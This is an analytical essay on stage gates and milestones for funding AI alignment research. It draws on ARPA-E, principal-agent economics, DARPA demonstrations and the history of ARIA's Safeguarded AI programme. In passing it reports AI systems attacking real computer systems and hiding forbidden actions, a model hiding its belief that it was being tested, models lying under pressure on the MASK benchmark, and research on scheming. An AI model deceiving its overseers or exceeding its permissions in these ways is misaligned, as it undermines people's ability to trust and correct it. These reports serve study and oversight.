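Changes of manager might have revealed that kind of attachment to projects, because a new manager has less reason to protect a predecessor's choices. About 70 per cent of ARPA-E's projects had at least one change of manager, but the National Academies found no significant relationship between such changes and early termination or the project's final rating. That is mildly reassuring, though the managers themselves gave the ratings.

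Some evidence also counts against discretion. The National Academies cite a study in which employees whom managers hired despite low test scores left sooner than those with higher scores. But an employer can check such a test against thousands of careers. Alignment has no test with that kind of record, so overruling a milestone is easier to justify than overruling a well-tested hiring exam.

Expert panels, which a funder might prefer, have a mixed record at predicting research results. Goldstein and Kearney review three analyses of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Li and Agha found that grants with better review scores led to more publications and citations. Fang and co-authors reanalysed the same data and found that scores predicted performance only among the top-rated grants. Lauer and co-workers found no such link at one institute after accounting for grant size. In a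 separate experiment, Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Both tendencies would be a problem in alignment, where the people who understand a line of research best often work on a competing one.

A panel helps mainly because its members may make different mistakes. Suppose a single reviewer would pass 60 per cent of sound research lines and 40 per cent of unsound ones. In the earlier example, a manager who followed this reviewer would get an expected value of 0.92, slightly less than with no gate. If three such reviewers judge independently and the majority decides, the expected value rises to 1.36. It rises further, to 1.42, if the manager stops a line only when all three reject it, because a line that two reject and one supports still has a 6.9 per cent chance of being sound, just above the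 threshold for continuing.

This gives some support to the ARPA-E managers' preference for projects with a champion. But the gain depends on the reviewers being independent. Three reviewers from the same school of thought may all dislike a project for the same reason, and then the panel is little better than one reviewer. A manager should therefore choose reviewers from different schools and read their separate opinions before they meet, rather than ask for a consensus.

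### Forecasts and decisions by exception

A manager can also ask people to record forecasts before phase one begins. This makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that they had expected a disappointing result all along.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a simple example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success and warned that progress might be hard to predict. In October it reported that it had met the goal early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September.

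Anthropic judged its own success, and "moderate confidence" is too vague to score. A percentage would let a funder calculate a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. After enough forecasts, the manager can see whose judgement deserves more weight.

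The most useful forecasts for a gate are pass rates. Before the test, each reviewer can estimate how likely a sound line of research would be to pass, and how likely an unsound one would be. If one school expects 70 per cent of sound lines and 30 per cent of unsound lines to pass, and a rival school expects 50 per cent of each, the averages are 60 and 40 per cent. If the line had a 10 per cent chance of being sound before the test, a failure lowers that to 6.9 per cent, and the manager should still continue, by a narrow margin. The estimates are still opinions, but the reviewers gave them before they knew which answer would help their friends.

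A funder can score a prediction that another laboratory will adopt a method within two years, but it may be a long time before anyone can score a prediction that the method will keep a superhuman system under control. A reviewer who is good at the first kind of forecast might be bad at the second.

A simpler approach is to continue every project unless something clearly goes wrong. That might be a central result that two other groups cannot reproduce, the departure of the only person who understood the work, or a counterexample like the one that led ARC's researchers to close most of a line of research in 2026. The manager has to explain only decisions to stop.

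Letting projects continue by default and stopping only exceptions can work well even if it catches few bad projects. Suppose it stops 30 per cent of unsound lines of research but only 5 per cent of sound ones. The expected value is then 1.80, almost the same as with the 70/30 gate. ARPA-E's managers did something similar, letting most projects run and ending a few that were in serious trouble.

The weakness of deciding by exception is that it spends more money on projects that should have been stopped. An average project costs 3.9 units under this approach, compared with about 2.4 under the 70/30 gate. A budget of 100 units would pay for about 26 projects instead of 42, and the total expected value would be about 46 instead of 78. A funder with plenty of good applicants and a fairly reliable test should therefore use the test. Deciding by exception makes more sense if the test is poor or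 few other projects are worth funding.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a large change in its research direction. Its main project had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

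Part of the reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to produce. But much of Lindsey's explanation is about other work the team could be doing. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what they write. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

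The team also had a promising alternative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published in May, describes a method that uses one language model to translate a model's internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

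The team had become less optimistic about the old project, but it had also found a better use for the money. If the 4 units for phase two could now buy other research worth 8, the stopping rule's threshold would rise to 8/60, or 13.3 per cent. A line of research that had just passed the 55/45 gate would have a 12 per cent chance of being sound, so the manager should stop it even though it passed. A milestone that tests only the original project cannot show this, so someone has to compare the project with the alternatives.

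The change seems reasonable, but it is too early to know whether it was right. The team will learn fairly soon whether its monitors catch misbehaviour, while full understanding, if achievable, might have taken ten years to show benefits. A team that judges itself by results within 18 months will tend to favour work that produces results in that time.

Several groups may also be making the same mistake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on full reverse-engineering a year earlier. If both teams were too pessimistic, two of the best-equipped groups in the field stopped work they should have continued, and each may have taken the other's decision as confirmation.

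Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, has moved in the opposite direction. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation made tests of current models its second priority. Apollo now concentrates on whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, because it thinks that tests of today's models cannot answer that question. A funder who supported both Apollo and Anthropic's team would be partly protected if either had judged wrongly, but would lose much of that protection by making both meet the same 18-month milestone.

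## How researchers respond to milestones

The calculation for an unreliable gate took the pass rates as fixed, but researchers' behavior can change them. Researchers read the milestone before they start and know that their jobs may depend on it. They may put more effort into whatever the manager measures, make an interim result look better than it is, or choose a safer project. Picking safer projects also changes how many sound lines of research the manager has to choose from.

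### Effort moves to the measured task

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model work with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. They introduce the model with a dispute over a proposal by some American school reformers to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, even gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test.

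In a simple version, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and earns a bonus for each unit of the first. If measurement error and risk do not matter, the best bonus is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × s

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and s is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work.

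Suppose a team can either raise its score on a benchmark, worth 1 per hour to the funder, or examine whether the benchmark means anything, worth 2 per hour. If each extra hour on the score takes half an hour from the other task, the best bonus is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the funder should not reward the score at all, even though a higher score is worth something and the funder can measure it perfectly. But if each extra hour on the score makes the other task easier, so that the team spends an extra quarter of an hour on it, the best bonus rises to 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. A manager should therefore prefer milestones that teach a team something useful while it prepares for them.

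Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless unless the unmeasured part gets done. They assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will do a reasonable amount of it without a bonus. That assumption seems fair for most alignment researchers, though a funder cannot count on it for every applicant.

Their other remedy is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with weak ones. A funder could set gates for a team that builds tools for detecting hidden objectives, and give a separate team an ungated grant to study whether success with those tools matters. A single team doing both under one set of milestones would have good reason to neglect the study.

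### Dressing up interim results

Venture capitalists often release money in stages and keep the option to abandon a company. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, show that this option gives the entrepreneur a reason to make short-term results look better than they are, which they call "window dressing". In an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they found that under an ordinary mixture of debt and equity the entrepreneur would always do it.

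Their solution is a security that the investor can convert into a large share of the company. Impressive results make the investor more likely to convert, which leaves the entrepreneur with less and so discourages exaggeration. A research funder usually has no shares to claim. The nearest equivalent may be to use a team's reported result as the baseline for its next milestone. If a team claims that its tool gains 30 points when it really gains 20, the manager can set the baseline at 30.

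This also punishes a team that really did gain 30 points. In *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018), researchers who expect the funder to react to their first result have a reason to secretly delay their first success. The delay makes the funder more pessimistic about the second stage, so the funder has to offer a larger reward to keep them working. Wolf's solution is to reward early success, largely with a longer deadline for the next stage. ARPA-E's managers sometimes did nearly the opposite, making later milestones harder when a team met one easily.

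According to *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015), total manipulation over two rounds of funding can be higher or lower than under a single long-term deal. The paper also suggests that measures against fraud do more good in the first round, so a manager who can afford only one thorough audit should probably do it at the first gate.

### When only the researchers know

Sometimes a manager cannot check an interim result and has to ask the team. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. They ask whether such reports can still be useful.

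In their model, a project needs two breakthroughs. The funder can see the second but not the first, and the researcher can secretly divert the money. With a single final deadline, a researcher who has not made the first breakthrough eventually gives up and starts diverting funds. If the funder threatens to dismiss anyone who reports no progress, everyone will report progress. Green and Taylor's best contract avoids both problems:

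1. The funder guarantees money up to a "soft" deadline.
2. At that date the funder asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough. If the answer is yes, the researcher gets a fairly short and strict deadline for the second.
3. If the answer is no, the project goes on probation. The funder may end it at random at any time until the researcher reports progress, which starts the same strict deadline.

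Researchers gain little by falsely claiming a breakthrough, because the claim starts a deadline they will probably miss. They also gain nothing by hiding a real one, because the funder might end the project before they report it. If the chance of termination were 10 per cent a month, about 53 per cent of projects would survive six months of probation. Green and Taylor had not seen a funder use explicitly random deadlines, but they compare such deadlines to the vague penalties for late reports at American science agencies.

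They also found that the funder does better if reporting takes the researcher a little effort, so some paperwork may be worthwhile.

This contract works only if the funder can recognise final success. It could suit a theorem whose proof referees can check, but not a project meant to show that a future AI system will be safe, because a team could falsely report success at the second stage too. Green and Taylor also assume that everyone knows from the start that the project is good, whereas an alignment funder usually sets a gate because nobody knows whether it is.

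### What gaming does to the value of a gate

In the earlier example, with 10 per cent of research lines sound, obeying the 70/30 gate was worth 1.84 units per project, compared with 1.0 for no gate. Suppose teams with unsound lines learn to game the milestone, and their pass rate rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The chance that a project passes is now 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.61, and the value of obeying the gate is:

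0.1 × 0.7 × 60 − 1 − 0.61 × 4 = 0.76

The funder would now do better with no gate. With the gate, it still loses three sound lines per hundred projects, but it saves the cost of the second phase on only 39 projects instead of 66. The gate breaks even when about 53 per cent of unsound lines pass.

A manager who knew about the gaming could limit the damage by funding lines even if they failed the gate, because a line that failed would still have a 7.7 per cent chance of being sound, above the 6.7 per cent needed to justify phase two. The gate would then add nothing, and the teams would still have spent time preparing for it. A manager who did not know about the gaming would see more teams passing and might conclude that the programme was going well.

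Gaming does less harm if sound teams do it too. If gaming raises their pass rate from 70 to 85 per cent, the manager wrongly stops fewer of them, so obeying the gate is worth 1.6 units. This is not very reassuring, because teams with good results have less need to game the milestone.

### Why exploration needs tolerance of failure

Besides changing how researchers work or report on a project, a gate may affect which projects they choose. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies a person who can repeat a familiar method, try a new one that will probably do worse at first, or do nothing.

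An example with invented numbers shows the problem. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good or useless. If it is good, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so its chance of success in the first year is 40 per cent. Over two years, 100 teams using the familiar method can expect 100 successes. If 100 teams try the new method and return to the familiar one after a failure, they can expect 40 successes in the first year and 62 in the second, or 102 in total, so exploration is slightly better.

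If a gate stops any team that fails in the first year, teams using the familiar method can expect 75 successes, while those that explore can expect 72. Explorers fail more often in the first year, and the gate stops them before they can return to the familiar method. With this gate, a team that wants to maximise its successes should stay with the familiar method.

Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Under this contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The threat of termination can help or hurt, because it discourages people both from doing nothing and from trying something new. Manso also considers prompt feedback essential, so the theory supports regular reviews even where it favors continuing projects that fail them.

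### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a fairly profitable recipe for the business district and said that nobody had tried the other locations. The best location was a school, where customers wanted a very different drink. A participant who moved there without changing the recipe would earn less at first.

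Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to five pay schemes. In two of them, the game ended after ten rounds if the stand had earned less than 800 francs, the game's currency. One of those two schemes paid 250 francs ($2.50) as compensation, which they call a "golden parachute".

| Pay scheme | People | First ten rounds spent outside the business district | At the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
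| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | about 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | about 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 82% | about 80% |
| Same, with the threat of termination | 71 | 47% | about 45% |
| Same, with the threat and compensation | 78 | 59% | about 65% |

The final column leaves out people whose game ended early.

The threat of termination removed nearly all the benefit of the scheme that tolerated early failure. Only 13 of the 71 people under the plain threat fell below the threshold, and most of the harm came from people who met it by staying in the business district. A funder who looked only at the projects it had stopped would miss this effect.

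The evidence that the compensation helped is weaker. People with compensation explored more in the first ten rounds, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0495). When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at where people had ended up after those rounds, the difference between the two termination groups could easily have been chance (p = 0.32). The harm from threatening termination without compensation was still clear on that measure.

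Ederer and Manso point out that the result depends on their threshold, which people could reach without exploring. This suggests checking whether a team could pass a given milestone by repeating what already works. A milestone that can be passed this way will tend to favour familiar methods, while one that only new work could pass might encourage exploration.

The lemonade stand game is a long way from alignment research. It lasted about an hour, little money was at stake, and a better location did exist. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, but only the Chinese part includes the two termination schemes. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026. Rosokha and Younge's laboratory study, *Motivating Innovation*, complicates the theory because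 it found that conditions that made people averse to losses increased their attempts at exploration. The best-known evidence on working scientists comes from biomedical researchers with long, forgiving grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

### Demonstrations by a fixed date

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle is an example of how dated milestones can shape AI research. It was part of Strategic Computing, a large programme that DARPA started in 1983. According to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), applications like the vehicle were meant to focus the programme's research and show its value to the armed forces.

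The milestones also had a political purpose. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper (not the business professor who named the stage-gate method), thought Congress would not pay for a general "technology base". A history of the programme, quoted in Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, sums up his reasoning as "there has to be a target date". Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought progress was too uncertain for target dates and that Cooper was imposing NASA's way of working, but Cooper got the larger budget.

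In an early demonstration in May 1985, the autonomous land vehicle followed about a kilometre of road near Denver at walking pace, as engineers at Martin Marietta, the prime contractor, report in *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985). More demonstrations followed, and Roland and Shiman write of "the tyranny of the demonstration" in *Strategic Computing* (2002). The engineers needed a vehicle that would work on a particular road on a particular day, so they relied on their own quick solutions. That left them less time to incorporate the vision research that universities were doing for the same programme.

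Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. The vehicle did follow the road, but one purpose of the project was to combine new research in a working machine, and a drive could succeed with little new research. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits this case well, with the drive as the measured task and the use of new research as the unmeasured one.

The demonstrations still had some value. The National Academies credit the vehicle with the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving. It is also hard to know what the engineers would have achieved without fixed dates, since a project with no deadline can drift too.

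The Pilot's Associate, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots in the same programme, had a less strict first milestone. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computation. Good Science Project reports that nobody considered this behind schedule, because the planners expected faster computers within a few years. The team could therefore show what its software did without hiding how slowly it ran. The system passed another demonstration in November 1989 but never entered service, so even an honest demonstration was limited evidence of whether the system would be used.

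### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In alignment research, a team may be able to meet a safety milestone just by using a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting capability progress as safety progress.

They first gathered dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into one capability score, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured roughly three-quarters of that variation. Finally, they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

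Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. Some tests of moral knowledge gave similar results, but several measures of social bias had little relation to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models looked clearly less safe because they knew more.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since people benefit when a model repeats fewer misconceptions. But a funder of safety research wants improvements that would not have happened anyway. If a milestone requires a ten-point rise on TruthfulQA, and switching to the year's new model provides eight of those points, the team has contributed two. Rerunning the baseline with the new model, as in the plan for detecting hidden objectives, excludes the other eight from the measured gain.

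A low correlation with capability is not enough to show that a benchmark measures safety either, because a benchmark that scored models at random would also have almost none. The correlations could also change once funders attach money to a benchmark, because teams might find ways to raise the score that improve neither safety nor capability.

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), some of the same researchers introduced a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy more carefully. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model counts as lying only if it contradicts its own stated belief, so it gets no credit for knowing more facts. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models that did well on truthfulness tests lied under pressure. A manager could use such a benchmark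 in a milestone with more confidence than they could use TruthfulQA.

### Looking under the streetlight

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field has drifted towards problems on which people can make visible progress. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares this drift to the joke about a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Newcomers try the central problems, make no progress, and move to something easier. Those with results to show then attract money and recruits. After a few years most of the field works on the easier problems, even if everyone is honest.

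Wentworth does not blame stage gates, and the drift could happen without them. But a gate would probably strengthen it, because a team on a central problem may have nothing to show after a year. The gate calculation suggests that this could matter more than gaming. With the original 70/30 pass rates and no gaming, the value of the gate depends on the share of sound lines among the projects that researchers propose:

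value = 40.4 × share of sound lines − 2.2

When 10 per cent of lines are sound, this gives a value of 1.84. If the gate leads researchers to avoid risky but sound lines, and the share falls to 7 per cent, the value drops to 0.63. The gate's benefit disappears when the share falls to about 8 per cent, which means losing about a fifth of the sound lines. For gaming to cancel the benefit, it had to raise the pass rate of unsound lines from 30 to 53 per cent. The manager is also less likely to notice the lost lines, since nobody keeps records of projects that researchers decided not to propose.

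Wentworth's evidence is mainly personal observation of the field, and others can reasonably describe the same history differently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards measurable tasks because its members thought they needed feedback to avoid fooling themselves. Research on an easier problem may also produce tools for a harder one. The disagreement is partly about whether people can make any progress on the central problems without feedback. If they can't, a funder loses little by setting milestones that exclude work on those problems. Wentworth thinks sufficiently skilled people can, and would recruit researchers with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. Nobody has tested this by giving such people several years of secure funding and comparing their work with that of a group funded by milestones.

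### Which remedies have evidence behind them

For managers who want to keep their gates, the most familiar answer to these problems is to bring in independent testers, who make it harder for a team to exaggerate its results. DARPA's later speech programmes are fairly good evidence that this can work, since outside groups trusted the tests enough to enter without funding. In the gate calculation, testers who reduced the pass rate of unsound lines from 60 to 40 per cent would raise the value of the gate from 0.76 to 1.48 units per project. A well-informed manager could get 1.0 without testers by ignoring the gamed result, so it would be worth paying them up to 0.48 units per project, or about half the cost of phase one.

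However, independent testers cannot do much about misdirected effort. An honest examiner would have stopped the teacher in Greenville from handing out answers, but her colleagues could still have spent the whole year on basic skills.

Hidden test sets worked in speech research, but an AI model may recognise that it is being tested even when the test set is hidden. Hiding the test set also doesn't help when the benchmark tracks capability, because a larger model will usually do better on the hidden questions too.

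A manager can also renegotiate milestones as results arrive, so that a team doesn't have to pursue a target that no longer makes sense. ARPA-E's records show that managers do this often, but not that researchers take better risks as a result. Green and Taylor's model supports tolerating some delay, but Manso argues that a funder has to commit to a long-term plan. A researcher may reasonably doubt the promises of a manager who can rewrite any target. The manager could reduce this doubt by promising that changes will extend deadlines or replace bad tests, but never raise a target the team has already agreed to.

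The remaining option is to give credit for informative failure. The compensation scheme in Ederer and Manso's experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of this idea, and the results give it some support. Research funders could give this credit as six months of salary after a project ends, or as a guarantee that the team can apply for another grant without penalty.

Compensation would cost less than it might seem. At the 70/30 gate, 66 of every 100 projects fail, so paying each of them half a unit would lower the gate's value from 1.84 to 1.51. If the payment kept the share of sound lines at 10 per cent when it would otherwise have fallen to 7, it would be well worth the money, because the gate would be worth only 0.63 without it. If the payment prevented only half of that fall, the gate would be worth 0.90, which is better than 0.63 but slightly worse than having no gate.

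The lemonade experiment gives some reason to doubt the objection that people will do little work if failure is comfortable. Participants who earned nothing from the first ten rounds, but shared the profits later, spent more time on their early decisions than those on a fixed wage. They had something to gain from learning, as a research team would if its next grant depended partly on how much others could learn from its failure. Reviewers would still have to judge that, and a team can also exaggerate what others can learn from a failure. The manager can limit this by paying only for experiments that the team and a rival agreed beforehand would be worth running whatever the result.

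## What happened to the gates in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. In 2025 it published a series of gates with dates, and by mid-2026 it had dropped or replaced most of them. It made the largest cut before choosing the team that would do the work, so nobody had missed a milestone.

### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

The programme's first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, thought that the usual ways of checking an AI system give too little assurance. Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that testing a model with a list of questions can reveal problems but can't rule them out, because a user may still cause harm with a question that was not on the list. He saw the same weakness in red-teaming.

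Dalrymple's alternative was a "gatekeeper" that would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the place where a system will operate, such as an electricity grid.
2. They add a safety specification, which states precisely what must not happen and how unlikely it must be.
3. A powerful AI system produces a controller for the grid, and a proof that the controller meets the specification.
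4. A small, simple program checks the proof.
5. The controller runs the grid only if the proof passes, and a more cautious backup takes over if the safety checks fail.

A specification for the grid might be:

P(the AI's actions injure someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing) ≤ p

People affected by the grid would help choose p. A proof of this statement covers every situation in the mathematical model, including those nobody thought to test, but it does not cover any kind of fault the engineers left out of the model.

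Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection from sceptics:

- Scaffolding, later called tooling, would provide the languages and software for writing models and checking proofs. Sceptics said that nobody could formally specify what safety means in the real world.
- Machine learning would train AI systems to write the models, find the proofs and produce the controllers. Sceptics said that such controllers could not compete economically.
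- Applications would put the whole method to work in an industry. Sceptics said that companies would choose ordinary AI instead.

The programme ultimately aimed to change what governments and AI companies believed. In Dalrymple's simplified model, they choose whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the worst danger has passed. They base that choice on how long this would take and how much money they could make in the meantime. He guessed that people expected 30 years of research and about 3 per cent of the profits of unconstrained AI. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, cooperation would become a rational choice. ARIA later published delivery dates, but none were for checking whether anyone's expectations were changing.

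### The planned gates

ARIA gave most of the programme's documents the same title, so readers need the dates to tell them apart. This timetable combines dates from three calls for proposals issued in February, April and June 2025.

| Planned date | Gate or delivery |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the tooling teams' first requirements |
| About June 2026 | Go/no-go decision on each tooling team, after 12 months |
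| July 2026 | ARIA cuts the application areas to between two and four |
| September 2026 | Theory teams hand over a full specification of the modelling and proof language |
| August–September 2027 | Tooling teams finish the software, and the machine-learning organisation takes over its maintenance |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver usable products or real pilots |

The theory teams, who worked on the mathematics behind the tooling, had the loosest arrangement. Dalrymple expected them to change problems every quarter or every month. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. That makes sense when nobody knows which mathematics will be useful. However, many of the projects came from related branches, so the teams could have built on each other's work without producing anything that outsiders needed. In August 2026,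 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list showed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The list didn't include reasons, so some of the seven may have finished.

ARIA's £14.2 million February call for software teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), had a section headed "Technical metrics" that contained no numbers. After a year, ARIA would judge the core software teams on how well they had defined the software's requirements. If they passed, they would build the software, and ARIA would measure it against those requirements. The first phase would produce the standard for the second, which is a good way to use a gate when no standard exists yet.

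The teams designing the user interfaces would depend on reviews from researchers elsewhere in the programme. Users can tell whether a tool helps them, even if they can't describe a good one in advance. But these reviewers were also colleagues with the same funder, and might have been reluctant to write a review that ended another team's contract. ARIA also said that its decisions could reflect the programme's "evolving priorities", so a team could lose its funding even if it did everything it had promised.

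For the applications, Dalrymple looked for problems that come in several sizes, with the smallest almost trivial, a middle one routine for existing methods, and the largest beyond any of them. A team's progress could then be measured by the size of problem it could handle. One first-phase project was about power systems, where, according to the University of Oxford (2025), a lack of safety guarantees had kept operators from adopting controllers that learn together. The researchers planned to write safety specifications and a graded series of test problems.

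### An £18 million award without an agreed metric

The largest single award was for machine learning, the area with the least certain methods. ARIA split it into two phases. In the first, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In the second, one British non-profit would receive £18 million. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the April call for the first phase, ARIA wrote that "we don't yet know what approaches will prove most effective" and warned that it might fund nobody in the second phase.

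The second call opened on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. As set out in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the organisation would work on four objectives:

- modelling the world mathematically;
- reasoning consistently with those models;
- verifying that a plan is safe;
- training controllers that could pass the verification.

ARIA had no metric for any of these objectives, so it required applicants to propose a quantitative one for each and measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools. Applicants also had to forecast how each metric would change over two years, accounting for both their own work and general improvements in AI.

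Suppose a team measures how many of 100 controllers AI can find a valid safety proof for. Off-the-shelf tools work for 20. The team predicts that general AI progress will raise this to 40 by the end of 2027, and that its own work will raise it to 70. The team's work would then account for 30 of the proofs, at £0.6 million each if the whole £18 million went on this objective. If off-the-shelf tools instead reach 65 and the team still reaches 70, its work accounts for only five, at £3.6 million each.

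But the team could use the better AI too. If that took the team to 95, it would still add 30. So faster general progress makes a specialised team less valuable only if it replaces the team's work. If it complements that work, the team could be worth as much as before, or more.

Asking for forecasts was a good idea because it made applicants say what they would add to progress that was coming anyway. Letting them choose the metrics was riskier because an applicant could pick one on which it expected to do well, and ARIA would have struggled to compare applicants who had picked different ones. ARIA planned to refine the winner's milestones at the start of the project, which would have helped correct a self-serving choice of metric but would not have made applicants easier to compare.

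ARIA also allowed only ten pages for the application's technical questions, but up to 40 for questions about the organisation, including its governance, security and finances. It worried that people could misuse the results if the research succeeded. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

### The cancellation

ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalled telling Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but quickly agreed. The chief executive approved it in a call soon afterwards. Dalrymple recalled that applications were close to closing, so the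 conversation probably took place around the end of September.

Dalrymple's main reason was the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same pattern in its tests, and he pointed to a trend across the last four or five models. He now thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon "come online" without it.

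This was a reasonable but indirect basis for the decision. The METR chart that ARIA published with the interview tracks how well AI performs software research and development. Dalrymple had to infer from it that general models would also become good at modelling power grids and training verifiable controllers, and he had to assume that general progress would largely replace a specialised team's work. The applicants' forecasts might have helped him judge that, but he does not mention them in the interview.

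ARIA could have made the decision easier to defend by setting a rule in June. For example, it could have promised to cancel the award if off-the-shelf tools reached a stated score on a small set of test problems before October. Applicants would then have known the risk they were taking, and outsiders could have checked whether ARIA followed its rule.

ARIA lost little by cancelling, since it had spent at most £1 million on the first phase and could use the £18 million elsewhere. Under the stopping rule for go/no-go decisions, a better use for the money can justify ending even a sound project. The applicants lost more. Those without first-phase funding may have spent months writing a long proposal and finding backers for a competition that ended without a winner. ARIA had warned them that it might choose nobody, but not that it might stop the competition early.

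Later results suggest that Dalrymple was right about at least part of the work, since AI companies developed strong proof-finding systems without an £18 million award from ARIA. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, writing about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof.

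These results are weaker evidence about the other objectives, because finding proofs is getting easier more quickly than deciding what to prove. Engineers can state exactly what a piece of software should do, whereas a model of a power grid has to match equipment, weather and human behaviour. Even for Signal, the proofs depended on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people had to trust, and a human guided the agent that wrote specifications.

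### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of the applications work, months before the July gate when it would have chosen two to four areas. The application teams had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency said that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The demonstration would matter less if anyone could get the powerful model anyway.

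Existing projects could run to their planned end. One team had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Under the original plan, it could have competed for a larger second-phase award. ARIA dropped the second phase that teams had been preparing for, regardless of their results, and instead considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

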